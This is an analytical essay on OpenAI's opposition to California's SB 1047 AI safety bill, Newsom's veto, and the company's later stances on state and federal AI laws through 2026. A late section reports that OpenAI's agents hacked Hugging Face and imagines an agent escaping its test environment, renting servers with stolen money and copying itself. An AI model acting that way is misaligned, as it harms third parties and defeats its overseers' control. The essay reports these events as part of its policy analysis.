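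Warren and Trahan cited reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in a new version of Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft at first denied this and then admitted it. Microsoft was therefore at least partly at fault, but OpenAI's safety procedure was weak if a business partner could skip it.

The former employees linked to an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who said OpenAI had fired him partly over a memo about security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

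SB 1047 would probably not have prevented any of the five incidents, even if it had been in force. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 at about a fifth of the bill's threshold for covered models. The bill came closest to addressing the exit agreements, because it would have barred the developer of a covered model from stopping employees who wanted to go to the attorney general. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not claim that the bill would have prevented the incidents. They wrote that these had caused no catastrophe "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", and argued that a company with this record should not be the only judge of whether it keeps its promises.

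### Was the bill a list of promises OpenAI had already made?

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed" to SB 1047's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. They said the main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their word and hold them accountable if they did not. In his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener also presented the bill as turning existing commitments into law.

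The table compares the bill's main duties for developers with what OpenAI had promised or set up by August 2024.

| SB 1047 would have required | OpenAI's position by August 2024 | Already promised? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for critical harm before release | Internal and external red-teaming (White House); risk assessment at every stage (Seoul) | Yes |
| No release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No development or deployment if the company cannot reduce the risks enough (Seoul) | Yes, but the company sets the limit |
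| Protection against theft and misuse of the model | Restricted access to weights, secure storage and a programme against insider threats (White House) | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| A published safety and security protocol that the company must follow | A public report on each major model (White House); risk limits and plans for staying below them (Seoul) | Mostly |
| Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Work towards sharing information with governments and other companies (White House) | In part, with no deadline |
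| An anonymous reporting channel and protection for whistleblowers | Its own anonymous hotline since March 2024, and a handbook that prohibits retaliation | Only as company policy |
| The ability to carry out a full shutdown | No specific promise | No |
| A yearly outside audit of compliance | Outside experts test models, but nobody audits compliance | No, though Altman had proposed audits |
| A signed yearly statement to the attorney general, who can sue | Nothing comparable | No |

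"Largely" is fair for the safety measures. OpenAI had promised to test its models, protect them, hold back dangerous ones and publish its findings. The Seoul promise was stricter than the bill in one way, because it covered development as well as release, while SB 1047 would have let a company keep training and testing a risky model.

Most of the duties that OpenAI had not promised concern outside supervision, which fits the former employees' description of the main difference. The exception is the shutdown capability, a safety measure that Wiener had treated as one of the bill's two core provisions. OpenAI could have provided it easily, because the company keeps its most powerful models on computers it controls and doesn't publish their weights.

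The two men exaggerated when they called the requirements "extremely light-touch". Yearly audits under state rules and the risk of a penalty worth 10 percent of a training run's computing cost are real burdens. Anthropic more accurately called the burden manageable.

### What OpenAI answered

An OpenAI spokesperson told *Business Insider* that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. The article also quoted Kwon's argument for federal policies but misdated his letter to February. To show that OpenAI supported federal action, his letter cited three federal bills that the company endorsed.

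OpenAI gave Fortune a more general reply. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a spokesperson said OpenAI took pride in how capable and safe its AI systems had been, agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial, and promised that OpenAI would continue to engage with governments. Neither reply, as reported, addressed the five failures or the overlap between the bill and OpenAI's promises.

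Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of opposing regulation after calling for it, of using Congress as an excuse, and of fighting duties it claimed to accept. They did not separate these accusations, and whether the complaint about mischaracterisation is fair depends on which one is meant.

### Did OpenAI turn against regulation as such?

The former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation and that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." OpenAI had some reason to object to this sentence, because it gives the impression that the company opposed all regulation. Kwon had written that the company supported federal regulation. Saunders and Kokotajlo did discuss the federal argument elsewhere in their letter.

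But OpenAI's support for regulation had become much vaguer. In 2023 Altman asked for a licensing agency, compulsory tests and independent audits. In 2024 Kwon asked for "a clear federal framework" but did not name any duty that it should place on a company like OpenAI, and the three bills he listed contained no such duties.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing where Altman testified, published an outline for a federal law that was much closer to his testimony. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop advanced AI. Kwon did not mention the outline in the letter. He may have left it out because it was not a bill, or because OpenAI no longer wanted licensing.

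Kwon did not contradict Altman's testimony outright. He stopped asking for the most demanding measures Altman had requested, when California's legislature was about to vote on a milder version of them. This fits Gizmodo's suspicion that companies ask for regulation to influence its form. It would also fit an honest change of mind about licensing, but Kwon did not explain one.

### Did OpenAI change its mind about state law?

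OpenAI could ask for federal rules in 2023 and oppose a state bill in 2024 without contradicting itself. Altman had called for an American or a global agency, and the White House commitments were an agreement with the federal government, which planned to pursue "bipartisan legislation", meaning an act of Congress. Apart from the 2015 email, nothing that the former employees cited committed OpenAI to supporting state regulation of frontier models.

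Some tension over urgency remains. Altman had told senators that government intervention "will be critical" as AI systems became more powerful, but Kwon did not weigh his objections to a state law against the risks of waiting for Congress.

### Did OpenAI oppose duties it had already promised?

This is the strongest of the accusations. Kwon did not argue that SB 1047's safety measures were unworkable, which would have been difficult because most of them matched OpenAI's own promises.

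In his interview with Goldman, Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition to the bill "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, as he described it, OpenAI and others in the industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AI and get companies to commit to responses if their models crossed dangerous thresholds. The results would serve as "inspiration and a template for legislation and regulation."

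He was describing what people inside the company understood, and OpenAI may never have adopted the plan formally. He also qualified the remark with "in some sense". But the White House document supports the general idea. If the companies intended their promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, they expected such regulations.

A company can have good reasons to oppose a law that enforces its own promises. For example, it might promise to test its models for weapons risks and find, once it does, that the tests are crude and change every few months. It might then reasonably fear that a court would judge its 2025 tests by what experts knew in 2027. Anthropic had raised a concern of this kind, but Kwon did not, so he gave no reason in his letter why the law should not hold OpenAI to these promises.

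A complaint about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, showed the need for enforcement. Warren and Trahan cited a former employee who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet the model's shipping date. Under the voluntary commitments, an outsider would learn about the testing mainly from OpenAI's own report. If SB 1047 had applied to the model, an auditor would have read the unredacted protocol and checked whether the company had followed it. The attorney general could then have asked a court to step in.

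Saunders and Kokotajlo concluded that OpenAI's opposition was "raising questions about the strength of those commitments". That wording is reasonable, but the opposition does not show that OpenAI planned to break its promises, and the two men could not have known whether it did. They had less support for writing that federal efforts were no substitute for the bill "and OpenAI knows as much". Both had left OpenAI before Kwon wrote his letter, and a company's leaders can sincerely overrate the federal policies they prefer.

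Kokotajlo did have first-hand knowledge of how the company had changed. He told Goldman that about 30 people had once worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. These are one critic's estimates and impressions, and he admitted that he could not speak for everyone who had left. If he was right about the lobbying staff, their influence would help explain why OpenAI's position on the bill was so unlike Altman's testimony.

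### Employees who disagreed with their companies

On September 9, 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter supporting it. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and called the bill a "meaningful step forward". They also wrote that its demands on companies were "feasible and appropriate", according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

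Saunders and Kokotajlo signed, as did Jan Leike, the former OpenAI researcher who had complained about "shiny products", and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Tech.co cites a *San Francisco Standard* count of 37 signatories who still worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

The fifteen signatories at OpenAI were only about 1 percent of its staff, so they do not show what most employees thought. Many others may have agreed with Kwon, had no opinion or not wanted to contradict their employer in public. But the fifteen had little to gain by signing, and some of the signatories would have had to do the testing that SB 1047 required. Their view that the testing was feasible is better evidence on that point than Kwon's letter, in which he did not discuss whether OpenAI could comply.

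## Did the letter help to defeat the bill?

If the letter helped to defeat SB 1047, it did so by influencing Governor Newsom, because the legislature passed the bill. Kwon sent the letter to Wiener a week before the Assembly voted, with copies to the Assembly's members and to Newsom. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, by 48 votes to 16, and the next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 votes to 9. Newsom received the bill on September 9 and vetoed it on September 29, one day before his deadline.

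### The votes in the legislature

Published counts of the Assembly vote differ. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, lists 48 members voting for the bill and 16 against. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced 49 to 15, and KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported 41 to 16. KQED probably had an early count, because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll closes, and one late switch would explain the figure from Wiener's office.

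The legislature's action history on FastDemocracy lists the Senate vote as 30 to 9 and cites the page of the Senate's journal, while the Office of Senator Wiener gave it as 29 to 9. The legislature's figures are the ones to use, though none of the differences affected the outcome.

Opposition had grown since May, when the Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but support had fallen by only two votes. Seven of the 40 senators were absent in May and at most one did not vote in August, so most of the new opponents had probably not taken a side before.

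Seven of the 16 Assembly members who voted against the bill were Democrats, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley. Two Republicans voted for it. Fifteen members did not vote, which had the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly however many members take part.

Kwon's letter may have persuaded some of these members, but opposition had already been rising in the Assembly's committees before he wrote.

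Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. In August the bill had enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The Senate never voted on the veto. This is normal in California, where the legislature last overrode a governor around 1980.

### Who else wanted a veto?

Members of Newsom's own party had made much of Kwon's case to him before Kwon did. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House wrote to the governor urging him to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names them as Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Lofgren and Scott Peters.

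The members of Congress who urged a veto argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI's safety risks were "still in their infancy". They also thought the bill focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of visible ones such as misinformation and deepfakes. Members of Congress seldom intervene in state legislation, and the group admitted that its move was unusual, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

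Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on August 19, to the Assembly's speaker, with a copy to Newsom. In this letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, they welcomed the whistleblower protections, the public reporting and CalCompute. They still wanted lawmakers to reject the bill, for several reasons:

- There was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law.
- Federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would do more against CBRN threats.
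- A California law could not stop someone from publishing a model in another state, from where Californians could download it.
- If only a few large companies had to comply, they might gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect their position.

The two representatives added that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that the state should defer to Congress on this subject. Kwon made the same request two days later. The request was more persuasive from the representatives, given their record of defending state laws, than from Kwon, who had a company to protect.

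They were not wholly independent of the industry, however. Eshoo, Lofgren and Khanna all represented parts of Silicon Valley, and KQED reported that industry opponents of the bill had rallied Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help kill it.

Pelosi was probably the most influential opponent. She had led the House Democrats for two decades and represented San Francisco, where Newsom had been mayor. In a mid-August statement, she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). She repeated the criticism on KQED radio the day after the Assembly vote.

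Politico had reported that Wiener might one day compete with Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi replied that her objection had "nothing to do with elections". San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, usually an ally of Wiener, also asked for more consultation before any law was passed.

Business groups then wrote to the governor in quick succession:

- On August 28, eight organisations asked for a veto, among them Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Bay Area Council and TechFreedom, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In the joint letter that NetChoice (2024) published, they acknowledged the August amendments but argued that the bill's basic fault remained, because it "regulates model development instead of misuse".
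- On August 30, two trade associations sent SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which warned of damage to innovation, California's economy and national security. These were also Kwon's three main subjects.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its own request for a veto.

Google, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill, as did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and champions open-source software. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable after someone else modified it. He compared this to banning raw materials because somebody might make something dangerous from them. The bill was milder than a ban, since it required only reasonable care.

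Newsom was also under pressure to sign the bill, from prominent AI researchers, from employees of AI companies and from Elon Musk, who said that endorsing it was "a tough call".

### How much did companies spend on lobbying?

Google spent more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, the most of any organisation, according to CalMatters (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) calls this Google's largest quarterly total in the state.

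Very little of Google's lobbying money in those three months could have gone towards defeating SB 1047. The company gave $9.75 million to two associations, which ran advertisements against bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for all its other lobbying.

The amount OpenAI spent lobbying on SB 1047 is not public. CalMatters gives no figure for OpenAI, and California requires organisations to report their total lobbying spending each quarter but not their spending on each bill.

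### What reasons did Newsom give?

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought the state should also consider whether people used a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

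The table sets his reasons beside Kwon's.

| Subject | Kwon's letter | Newsom's veto message | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate | The federal government, not the states | A California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act | No |
| National security | Federal agencies are best placed to manage the risks | California does have a role; the federal AI Safety Institute is also developing guidance | Only on the value of federal expertise |
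| Innovation | The bill would slow it | The bill might curtail innovation that serves the public good | Yes |
| California's lead in AI | Engineers and companies may leave | The state has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies | Both value the lead, but Newsom predicts no departures |
| Narrower state laws | Acceptable on subjects such as deepfakes | He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks | Yes, though Newsom does not want to stop there |
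| Differing state laws | A patchwork would hold companies back | Not mentioned | No counterpart |
| China | The United States must stay ahead | Not mentioned | No counterpart |
| Size as the test for regulation | Not mentioned | The wrong test, because it ignores how people use a model | Newsom's point alone |
| Evidence | No complaint that the bill lacks it | Rules must rest on evidence about how AI systems are developing | Newsom's point alone |

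Governor Newsom sided with Wiener against Kwon's central argument. Accepting it would have left him no reason to pursue any state law on catastrophic risks, but he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that he would work with the legislature on a better approach.

Newsom's objections were closer to those of other opponents than to OpenAI's. The eight organisations had complained that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them, and Andrew Ng, the Stanford researcher, had told KQED much the same. Newsom's demand for evidence matches what Lofgren and Eshoo wrote on August 19.

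The objection about use does not fit the harms that SB 1047 addressed. If a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat first, the danger depends on the setting, and a small model can do as much harm as a large one. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot at home. In that case, the danger depends on the model's capabilities, which the developer is in the best position to test before release.

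Newsom's argument about smaller models was stronger, because no state agency could have extended the law to a model that was cheap to train but dangerous. SB 1047 also lacked a lower threshold for biological models like the one in Biden's executive order.

### Reactions to the veto

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He said it left developers of extremely powerful AI without binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

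Wiener also thought Newsom had contradicted himself by finding that the bill both "doesn't go far enough" and "goes too far", but both can be true, since a law that uses the wrong test can miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. Wiener's complaint about timing was stronger. He said he would have welcomed these criticisms from the governor's office while he could still change the bill. He had told KQED in August that he made many of the amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and with Newsom.

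Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Olle did not name a company or describe how one had influenced the governor.

Opponents of the bill welcomed the veto for different reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism". Lofgren praised the decision in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and repeated that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and written by the federal government. Newsom had agreed with her about the need for data but not about leaving the rules to the federal government.

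After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation appealed to the members of Congress who had asked for it. The group urged Pelosi and others to lead on national AI rules, starting with parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

### How much influence can OpenAI have had?

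Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that the veto followed "fierce opposition" from the technology industry, and named OpenAI first among the opponents, ahead of Meta. That timing does not establish that the opposition caused the veto.

Kwon and Newsom clearly agree on only one of the bill's faults, its effect on innovation, and Newsom did not need Kwon to raise it. He had warned against over-regulating AI at a San Francisco summit in May, three months before the letter. ALEC Action (2024), a conservative lobbying group, was already citing his warning to oppose SB 1047 while the bill was before the Assembly.

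OpenAI's letter could still have helped to defeat the bill, even if Newsom's stated reasons don't show it. Kwon's letter was dated August 21, the same day as Anthropic's mildly favourable one. Without Kwon's letter, Wiener could have cited Anthropic's as evidence that the companies building frontier models could accept the law. The letter also meant that Newsom could veto the bill knowing that the maker of ChatGPT opposed it too. This is plausible, but nothing Newsom has published confirms it, and his veto message named neither company.

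The letter was probably a minor influence at most. Without it, Newsom would still have faced opposition from Pelosi, eight members of Congress, Google, Meta and most of the state's business lobby. OpenAI's private lobbying is harder to judge, because spending reports do not describe conversations and California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence. If Altman or Kwon spoke to Newsom about the bill that September, the public might not know.

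## Which state AI laws has OpenAI accepted, and which has it resisted?

Kwon ended his letter by saying that states could still write "targeted AI policies" on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and could help build data centres and power plants. He added that OpenAI was ready to work with lawmakers in California and elsewhere on such measures. The company has since taken positions in all of these areas, and also on several frontier safety laws, a subject Kwon had wanted states not to regulate.

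### The subjects Kwon left to the states

Within days of its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI backed another California bill, AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, which would have required companies to label AI-made content, for example with watermarks. Kwon wrote to Wicks that new technology and standards could help people understand "the origin of content they find online", according to The Star's *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024), a Reuters story from August 26. OpenAI thought this especially important in an election year. The Assembly had already passed the bill 62 to 0, but it did not become law.

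The reports of OpenAI's support are therefore correct, and that support is consistent with what Kwon had told Wiener about deepfakes. It is less consistent with his complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A company offers the same image generator in every state, so differing rules on labels could cause the same trouble as differing rules on frontier models. Kwon may have thought this was a smaller problem, since a company can easily attach two labels to one picture.

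He offered to engage on hiring, but KQED named OpenAI among the technology companies that lobbied against Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill against discrimination by automated systems. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Nearly 100 companies from other industries also opposed the bill, and it failed. OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details rather than to the idea of state rules on bias.

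The company later accepted more regulation of data centres than Kwon had mentioned. In a policy agenda published on June 3, OpenAI (2026) supported state electricity tariffs that would make data centres pay for the extra costs they create, and rules requiring them to disclose their water and power use.

### A trade offered to the White House

After the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI took the dispute over frontier models to the federal government. The Trump administration had asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan, and on March 13 Chris Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent a submission whose first proposal was headed "Preemption".

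Lehane proposed a partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about their models' risks and abilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, protection from liability, and exemption from state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

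He gave two main reasons. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he feared that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also argued that China would benefit, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. California would indeed struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no American assets, but a state could still sue a Chinese company that did substantial business there.

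Kwon had asked for federal regulation, but Lehane's proposed partnership was "purely voluntary and optional". A company could have joined it, been exempt from state laws like SB 1047, and had no federal duty to test a model before release. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI opposed state rules only because it wanted binding national ones. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

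### The 2025 letter to Newsom

The Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill in July 2025, and OpenAI then put a smaller request to California. On August 11 Lehane (2025), by now chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom that the state should count a frontier developer as compliant with its requirements in either of two cases:

- The developer had signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they are following the EU's AI Act.
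- It had made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

Under this proposal, a company that signed the European code and then broke it would still have counted as compliant in California, unless the legislature added a condition. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and was working with CAISI, so it could have satisfied the state without doing anything new.

Lehane argued that overlapping rules would waste effort and that federal agencies, because they had access to sensitive information, could run tests that no state could. He also warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) blamed that law for making it much harder to build housing in the state.

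*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique published on Substack, distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. Harmonisation means aligning definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, which Lehane wanted, obeying one government's rules excuses a company from another's. Several passages the critique presents as quotations do not appear in his letter, but its main objection holds. California could not have enforced a federal testing agreement, and the public might never have seen the results.

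Lehane had a fair point about duplicate paperwork. If the EU and California both require a plan for managing catastrophic risk, a company should be able to write one document for both. The signed version of SB 53 includes a narrow form of his idea. It lets a state office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least about as strict.

### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

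Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI opposed the bill. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists it as an opponent, and GovTech called OpenAI and Meta "among the largest and most vocal" opponents. But according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), neither company publicly opposed the bill. The California Assembly's September 2025 summary of positions on the bill named several trade groups as opponents and did not mention OpenAI.

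Some of the confusion comes from Lehane's August 2025 letter. GovTech described it as a warning about SB 53, but Lehane never named the bill and referred only to requirements "being contemplated in California". His proposal would still have severely weakened SB 53 by excusing the largest developers from the state's requirements. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* incorrectly states that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that year, and Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until 2025.

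OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 either (Fortune, 2025), but when Newsom signed it, the company said it was pleased with the law's "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

OpenAI was more active in private than in public. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that California and New York passed their laws after "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists", and that the results largely matched the company's preferences. Lehane told Politico that he and his colleagues had been especially successful working through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one company had outsized influence.

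Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI and has a grievance, because the company subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But his account fits with Lehane's, because both describe a company trying to shape the law.

OpenAI lobbied to limit the bill, stayed publicly neutral on it, and accepted the law once Newsom had signed it. "Opposed" is therefore too strong if it means a declared position, and "supported", the word Lehane used in September 2026, is too generous for the months before the signing.

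### Reverse federalism

In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the company's new approach to Politico as "reverse federalism". If several large states passed matching laws on catastrophic risk, they would create a national standard in practice, which Congress could later adopt.

Lehane said that regulation was certain in states like California and that the question was "what kind". He took the method from the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists had helped to pass nearly identical state laws while Congress failed to act. Many privacy advocates considered those laws too favorable to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules on AI.

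Calvin said OpenAI had weakened New York's RAISE Act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it close to California's law. In OpenAI's view, the same changes removed a conflict between the two states' rules. Both can be true, because New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill than the one that became law.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 in Illinois is harder to explain as an effort to weaken regulation, because SB 315 adds compulsory outside audits to the reporting duties in the California and New York laws. Calvin had expected the company to push for a copy of those laws, without audits, and said he was pleasantly surprised. He thought Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

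That spring OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harms if they had published their safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let the attorney general seek damages from a developer that had merely failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI was therefore willing to let an auditor check its work, but it also wanted protection from damages if that work was careless.

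In its June agenda, OpenAI endorsed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It also said it would support preempting state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed. The Institute for Security and Technology interpreted OpenAI's federal blueprint, published the day before, as a plan to write those three state laws into national law.

On July 15, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should agree on a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, and add little else. He warned them against "policy creep" and wrote that they should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. His views on these points were still close to Kwon's.

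### Chatbots and children

OpenAI has been more willing to accept state rules on young users. In January 2026, it and Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about technology, jointly backed a proposed California ballot initiative, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The two had previously filed rival measures.

In a letter to Newsom on August 28, OpenAI (2026) supported a bill on the same subject, SB 1119, which would require companies that offer companion chatbots to determine users' ages, assess risks to children in advance, undergo independent audits and give parents controls. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, wrote that California could "set a strong standard" and did not ask the state to wait for Congress.

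Her letter also shows what OpenAI had at stake. She praised the legislature for keeping teenagers' access to chatbots and for allowing "responsible uses of memory", a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. She also wrote that ChatGPT already had many of the protections the bill would require, which would have left OpenAI with less work to do than a rival without them.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

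In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and on August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend it. Constantin noted that no other major AI lab had yet called for changes to the law.

The company wanted to add requirements that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents" and strengthen security at every stage of development so that a model could not get around internal controls.

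OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition might not cover an agent that escaped its test environment, rented servers with stolen money and copied itself onto them, if it never accessed another company's confidential data. SB 1047's broader list of reportable incidents might have covered it.

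The request still put OpenAI's position closer to SB 1047, whose duties would have begun before training, than to SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but after a failure during testing, it wanted the law to cover models still in development.

On September 9, Lehane (2026) went much further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity standards and incident reports. He wrote that it should apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier and that Congress should pass it before adjourning. He also wrote that developers should have to notify an organisation promptly in writing if their models broke into its systems.

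He also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 was the children's chatbot bill.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic genes, or the machines that produce them, to follow federal screening standards.

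Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsements came too late to affect the bills' wording, but they could still influence Newsom's decision whether to sign.

SB 813 shows the change best. In July Lehane had told states to stay out of highly technical reviews. In September he still preferred federal assessment, but wrote that without it California could "help establish the rules of the road". The state would choose the assessors rather than test models itself, so he kept Kwon's view that the federal government has the better experts, but no longer concluded that states should wait. AB 1864 concerns biological weapons, one of the CBRN risks that Kwon wanted federal agencies to manage. Under this bill, California would give legal force to federal standards, and gene-synthesis companies,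 not OpenAI, would bear the cost.

| Subject | Kwon, August 2024 | Lehane, July and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | The federal government should regulate instead | States should act until Congress does |
| Differing laws | A patchwork would slow innovation | A patchwork is still harmful, so states should pass matching laws |
| National security | Federal agencies manage the risks best | Federal agencies should lead the testing, but California can set rules for outside assessors in the meantime |
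| Federal duties for developers | None named | Testing, independent assessment, security standards and incident reports |
| Innovation | SB 1047 would slow it | Safety rules build the trust that adoption needs, and development may have to slow or stop |
| China and American leadership | A federal framework would protect the lead | A technical lead will matter little without public trust |

### A principle or an interest?

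OpenAI can describe these positions as one principle applied to changing circumstances. It has preferred national rules throughout, and it turned to the states because Congress passed none. Matching state laws also avoid the patchwork Kwon complained about. The company has accepted burdens too, including audits in Illinois and a proposed duty that would have applied to its own accident in July.

Congress's inaction cannot explain the timing, though. Wiener had already cited it on the day of Kwon's letter, and Kwon had not proposed that states act in the meantime. It also doesn't explain the March 2025 submission, in which Lehane wanted Washington to block state rules without replacing them with binding federal ones. By 2026, however, California and New York had passed laws anyway, and OpenAI had seen its own models do serious damage.

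One reason to suspect self-interest is Lehane's remark that regulation in these states was coming regardless. A company that believes this has good reason to support the mildest version and spread it. The state laws he favoured mostly avoid new liability, and he did not propose any in September. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request to strengthen SB 53 might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. This is plausible for rivals approaching the frontier, but less so for start-ups, which OpenAI wanted the rules to exempt.

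Critics also point to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend without limit on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain" AI development, and by October 2026 it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Politico reported that its network had also spent well over $1 million against the House candidacy of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasted Lehane's praise for state laws with the group's campaign to preempt them.

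OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally, and the *New York Times* reported in September that they had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. The donation is therefore weak evidence of company policy, but better evidence that one of the company's leaders was paying to elect opponents of strict AI laws while his colleagues praised some of those laws.

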